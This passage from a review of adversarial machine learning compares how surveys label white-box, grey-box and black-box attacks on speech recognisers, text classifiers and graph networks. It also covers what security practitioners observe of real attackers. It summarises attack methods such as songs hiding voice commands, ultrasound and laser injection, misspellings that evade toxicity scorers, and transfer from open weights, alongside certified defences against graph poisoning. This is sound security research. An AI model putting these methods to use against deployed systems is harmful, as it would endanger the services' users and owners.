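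These guarantees apply to a finished network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses attackers who change the graph before training. The method divides the links into groups and trains a separate network on each. A fixed rule assigns each link to a group using only its two nodes' features, so adding or removing a link affects only one network. If 37 of 51 networks vote for one class and 14 for another, changing any 11 links can at worst narrow the vote to 26 to 25, which leaves the prediction unchanged.

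On images, a similar method with 1,000 groups certified half of the test set against 392 false labels. Graphs have too few links and labels to divide so finely. With more than 50 groups on Cora-ML, the separate graphs have almost no links left, and a network trained on one does no better than a classifier that ignores links, which is safe from attacks on links anyway. Dividing the labels among 80 groups lowers a GCN's accuracy from 79% to about 40%. Gosch and colleagues therefore add to each group links and labels that a model predicts from that group's own data. This improved the guarantees on several datasets while keeping accuracy competitive, but the method can never certify more changes than half the number of groups, however well the separate networks do.

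## What published studies assume and what real attackers know

Counting attacks is one way to test the claim that most of them need full access. Several surveys have tables that label each attack by what the attacker knows. The speech surveys are by Abdullah and colleagues (2020), Yuxuan Chen and colleagues (2021), and Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (*Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, 2022). The text survey is by Huq and Pervin (2020). Their tables give these totals.

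| Survey | Attacks | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and speaker recognition, 2020 | 18 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 "no-box" |
| Speech recognition, 2021 | 46 | 21 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Speech recognition, 2022 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 1 in both versions |
| Text, 2020 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 5 in both versions |

White-box attacks are a clear majority only in the smallest table, but the larger speech tables also include attacks that have little to do with adversarial examples. Of the 25 black-box attacks in the 2021 survey, 11 exploit the microphone, for instance by sending it commands as ultrasound or laser light. Another four exploit how voice assistants interpret words, for example by using names that sound alike. Among the 24 attacks on the acoustic model, the neural network that turns sound features into characters or speech sounds, 18 are white-box. Similarly, in the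 2020 table, eight of the 12 attacks that leave the recording sounding clean are white-box, compared with one of the other six.

Text attacks divide more evenly. Of the 20, 13 have at least one version that uses full access to the model, and 12 have at least one that doesn't. Of the six attacks in the table for character edits, four are black-box and two have both white-box and black-box versions. HotFlip, which is white-box, is in a separate table because it can also replace whole words.

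Most existing graph attacks are grey-box, according to *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024). Nettack and Metattack are examples, although Xu and colleagues and Geisler and colleagues used the target model's own gradients.

Studies usually assume full access to the model for adversarial examples against speech recognisers, but not for character edits to text. Most graph attacks assume access to the data instead. These counts are several years old, but newer work still includes both white-box and black-box attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers attacks on machines that take audio input, lists white-box attacks from as late as 2022 and black-box ones from 2023. For text, *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports that black-box attacks have become more prominent because real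 services often return only a label or a confidence score.

### What the labels mean

The surveys define their terms differently. Abdullah and colleagues divide a speech system into five parts: the task and its training data, the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the model itself and the decoding. Their white-box attacker knows all five, their grey-box attacker knows some, and their black-box attacker knows only the task. A "no-box" attacker doesn't know even the task, like someone trying to evade a telephone surveillance system they can never query.

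In *Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems* (2024), a grey-box attacker knows some of the model's parameters, whereas in graph research a grey-box attacker knows none of them. The meaning of "black-box" varies just as much. In the 2024 paper on graph poisoning, a black-box attacker knows the whole graph and lacks only the training labels and the parameters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) classifies black-box attackers by whether they can query the target and how much of its output they see.

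As a result, the same attack can get different labels:

- Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm for spoken words is black-box in the 2020 and 2022 surveys but white-box in the 2021 one.
- Taori and colleagues' attack on DeepSpeech, which needs detailed probabilities but no parameters, is grey-box in 2020 and black-box in the two later surveys.
- TextBugger has both a white-box and a black-box version, but *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) gives it only as an example of a white-box attack.

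Some attacks appear to be mislabeled. Huynh and colleagues describe an attack by Wang and colleagues as estimating the gradient from queries, but they class it as white-box. Reclassifying it as black-box would change their count from six white-box and two black-box attacks to five and three.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found the same confusion in computer security. They quote one paper whose "white-box" attacker has the model's parameters but not its training data, and another whose "grey-box" attacker knows almost everything except the training data.

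Even if the labels were consistent, they would not show what an attack needs, because they record only what the researchers used. For example, Huynh and colleagues list an attack by Kreuk and colleagues as white-box, but also report that its adversarial examples worked on two models whose parameters Kreuk's team had not used. Huq and Pervin, by contrast, class DistFlip as black-box, although Gil and colleagues trained it on changes that HotFlip had chosen using the gradients of their own classifier. The tables are therefore evidence that researchers often assume full access, but not that attackers need it.

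### Why researchers assume full access

Open models are the easiest to study. Abdullah and colleagues' examples of white-box access are open-source recognisers such as Kaldi and DeepSpeech 2, which any laboratory can download, while their black-box examples are commercial assistants and services. Most commercial services charge for each query, and too many queries may alert the owner. Apruzzese and colleagues add that researchers struggle to find a working commercial system open to security tests, or to build a realistic copy of one.

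Gradients also save computation. HotFlip was about 90 times faster than trying every character change, and an attacker who can only query the model may need thousands of queries to estimate a gradient.

Testing against the worst case is a better reason to assume white-box access. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), which proposes a detector of AI-generated text, uses a white-box attack to test the detector against the best-informed opponent possible. *Divided We Fall* (2025) argues that real attackers can't get white-box access, and that white-box attacks are therefore better suited to research and testing. This reasoning makes sense for a defence, because a stronger attack gives a tighter upper limit on robustness. It is a weaker justification for a paper that presents a new attack as a practical threat, since the danger depends on whether anyone could carry out the attack.

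Studies assume access to gradients partly out of habit, because speech researchers adapted gradient attacks that were first developed for images. According to Huynh and colleagues, the first gradient-sign attack on raw speech ran into vanishing gradients, which shrink towards zero as they pass backwards through a recurrent network. Gong and Poellabauer, who designed the attack, replaced the target model's recurrent layers with convolutional ones to suit their method, a change an outside attacker can't make.

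Gradient methods also influence which parts of a system researchers attack. The 2021 survey lists 24 attacks on the acoustic model but only four on language components, none of them white-box. Yuxuan Chen and colleagues think this is because most language components are not differentiable, which makes gradient methods hard to apply. Researchers may therefore most often attack the parts with convenient gradients, which are not necessarily the weakest.

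Graph researchers have settled on the grey-box setting as a compromise. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* calls full access to the model a strong but often unrealistic assumption, and uses the grey-box setting to balance realism against the ability to find a model's weaknesses.

### What security companies see

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group of academics and security staff from companies such as Meta and Norton, wrote a position paper that combines three case studies with a review of published research. The project grew out of a 2022 seminar at which people from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

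The researchers first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. A cybersecurity company then gave them data from the deep learning detector it uses to find phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 samples, so human experts had to check them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers also published screenshots of 100 phishing pages that had evaded the detector. In the pages they examined closely, they found simple tricks that have been known for decades, and no evidence that the attackers had used gradients.

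This is real evidence about what phishers do, but the sample includes only pages about which the detector was unsure. A good adversarial example can make a classifier confident in a wrong label, as when HotFlip's "mooP" changed a news item's label with 95% confidence. A phishing page that fooled the detector this thoroughly would not have reached the experts. It is also hard to tell from a finished page how its author chose the changes. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that real attackers may compute gradients, but that nobody can yet prove it. Their evidence therefore does not fully support the claim in their paper's title.

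The second case study describes Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response is delayed and combines several layers, so a spammer may not know which message triggered it, or even that a model was involved. This hinders query-only attacks at least as much as gradient attacks, because query-only attacks need a clear answer to every query. They are therefore not necessarily a realistic alternative to white-box attacks.

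In a 2021 competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, without seeing inside it. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The number of queries can therefore be a misleading measure of effort, because it leaves out the time people spend thinking about each one.

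Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Only three gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured human effort. Half released their code. This research rarely considered the attacker's budget, but the review covers only security conferences, and much of the work on speech, text and graphs appeared elsewhere.

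### Newer evidence on fraud, intrusion and voice

Later work on security mostly agrees, although some of it repeats the same evidence. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) observes that phishers often evade detectors with very simple changes. It also argues that real attackers probably have partial knowledge of the defences, so neither the white-box nor the strict black-box assumption fits them.

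*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) considers systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or query it, and its features depend closely on each other, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper concludes that the practical attacks are simple changes made blindly. However, its claim that real gradient attacks are lacking is not an independent observation, because it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others.

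Lists of incidents can overstate the threat from real attackers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from a public list called MITRE ATLAS. In some cases, academics had attacked a working product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. Such a case shows that an attack is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often criminals use it.

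*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) responds to the objection that real attackers don't compute gradients. It assumes they would run much the same search as a gradient attack, but pick candidate changes at random and keep the best. If so, the gradient saves effort but isn't essential, which fits the results on text.

For voice systems, most of the published evidence comes from laboratories. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a 2023 attack that fooled fake-voice detectors more than 80% of the time using only queries, though it needed many of them. Another attack in the survey trains a surrogate to imitate the detector. An impostor may not need to query the detector or train a surrogate. Abdullah and colleagues point to extensive research on replay attacks, in which the attacker records someone's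 voice and plays it back, and *Safety in Embodied AI* lists an attack that uses voice cloning. These methods need a sample of the victim's voice, but no information about the model.

### Tests on commercial services

The best-known tests on speech systems began with full access to the model and later relied more on querying it. CommanderSong, which Xuejing Yuan and colleagues published in 2018, hid spoken commands in songs. The attackers had full access to their main target, the open-source recogniser Kaldi. The attack worked both with sound files and through a loudspeaker. According to the 2021 survey, the signal-to-noise ratio was 14 to 18.6 dB for files but only 1.3 to 1.5 dB over the air. At 1.4 dB, the added sound has about 85% of the song's amplitude.

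Devil's Whisper (2020), by Yuxuan Chen and colleagues, extended this attack to commercial devices whose parameters were secret. The attackers saw only the final transcripts. According to Abdullah and colleagues, the attack took 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. It still used gradients, but from models the attackers ran themselves, including one that approximated the target. Over the air, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 8 to 12 dB, so the added sound was quieter than CommanderSong's but still had between a quarter and two-fifths of the song's amplitude. In 2021, Yuxuan Chen and colleagues reused the method for two commands, and both worked on two large companies' speech services. These results show that the attack was possible, but two commands are too few to give a success rate.

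Some attacks on commercial speech services use no gradients. In the table by Abdullah and colleagues, two attacks that exploit the way speech systems process sound take 10 and 15 queries and finish in seconds. The first produces a command that people hear as noise. The second leaves the recording sounding clean but only makes the transcript wrong. Both need far fewer queries and far less time than Devil's Whisper, but neither hides a chosen command in a normal-sounding recording.

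The simplest test on text, and one of the earliest, dates from 2017. Hosseini and colleagues made small, visible changes to the spelling of toxic words in comments, then submitted the comments to Perspective, a toxicity scoring service built by Google and Jigsaw. The scores fell, even though the researchers had no access to the model and, as Huq and Pervin describe it, no calculated method. Huq and Pervin don't report how often this worked, and the service may have changed since. Because changes made by hand can lower such scores, gradients may explain only part of Gil and colleagues' later success against a commercial toxicity scorer.

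### Open weights and cheap tricks

In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues argued that white-box attacks on speech would matter in practice only if the attacker knew the target perfectly or the adversarial examples transferred to it. They considered both unrealistic. Openly released weights have weakened this argument. If a company uses a public model unchanged, anyone can download it and compute its exact gradient. Kapoor and colleagues note that practitioners increasingly fine-tune and deploy such models. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the risk. In *TransferBreaker*, attacks made on public recognisers also ruined the transcripts of private versions. The attacker must still find out which public model the company started from, and making the recogniser output chosen words is much harder than ruining its transcript.

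A company that has fine-tuned a public model might therefore want to estimate its risk from transferred attacks. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every attack from every possible surrogate, so they propose choosing a few surrogates by their similarity to the company's model. They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks respond internally to the same inputs and gives a score from 0 to 1. At least one surrogate should be very similar to the target and at least one very different, because surrogates that resemble each other would probably reveal the same weaknesses. Image networks mostly score between 0.32 and 0.57, and for these Cox and Bunzel suggest treating scores above about 0.55 as very similar and scores below about 0.35 as very different. They recommend more than two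 surrogates, preferably five or more. A regression then estimates the overall risk from the test results.

This proposal has no experiments behind it, and the speech results suggest a problem. Some of Abdullah and colleagues' copies of DeepSpeech had the same training data, architecture, settings and random seed. They would presumably have been scored as very similar, yet audio made to produce a chosen command on one copy never produced that command on another. An estimate would have to account for the attacker's goal as well as how similar the models are.

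Open weights give attackers a model's gradients, but security practitioners argue that this doesn't make gradient attacks the easiest option. One practitioner quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues says that most of the effort goes into building a tool that produces many varied attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than into computing an adversarial example. Attackers have little reason to build such a tool if their old phishing tricks still work or if they can get an insult past a filter by misspelling it.

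The reply is weaker when the attacker wants a recording that sounds normal but produces a chosen command. Every such attack in the 2020 speech table uses gradients or a long guided search. Ultrasound and lasers can also deliver a hidden command, but they need special equipment within range of the device. An altered song can reach its victims as an ordinary sound file.
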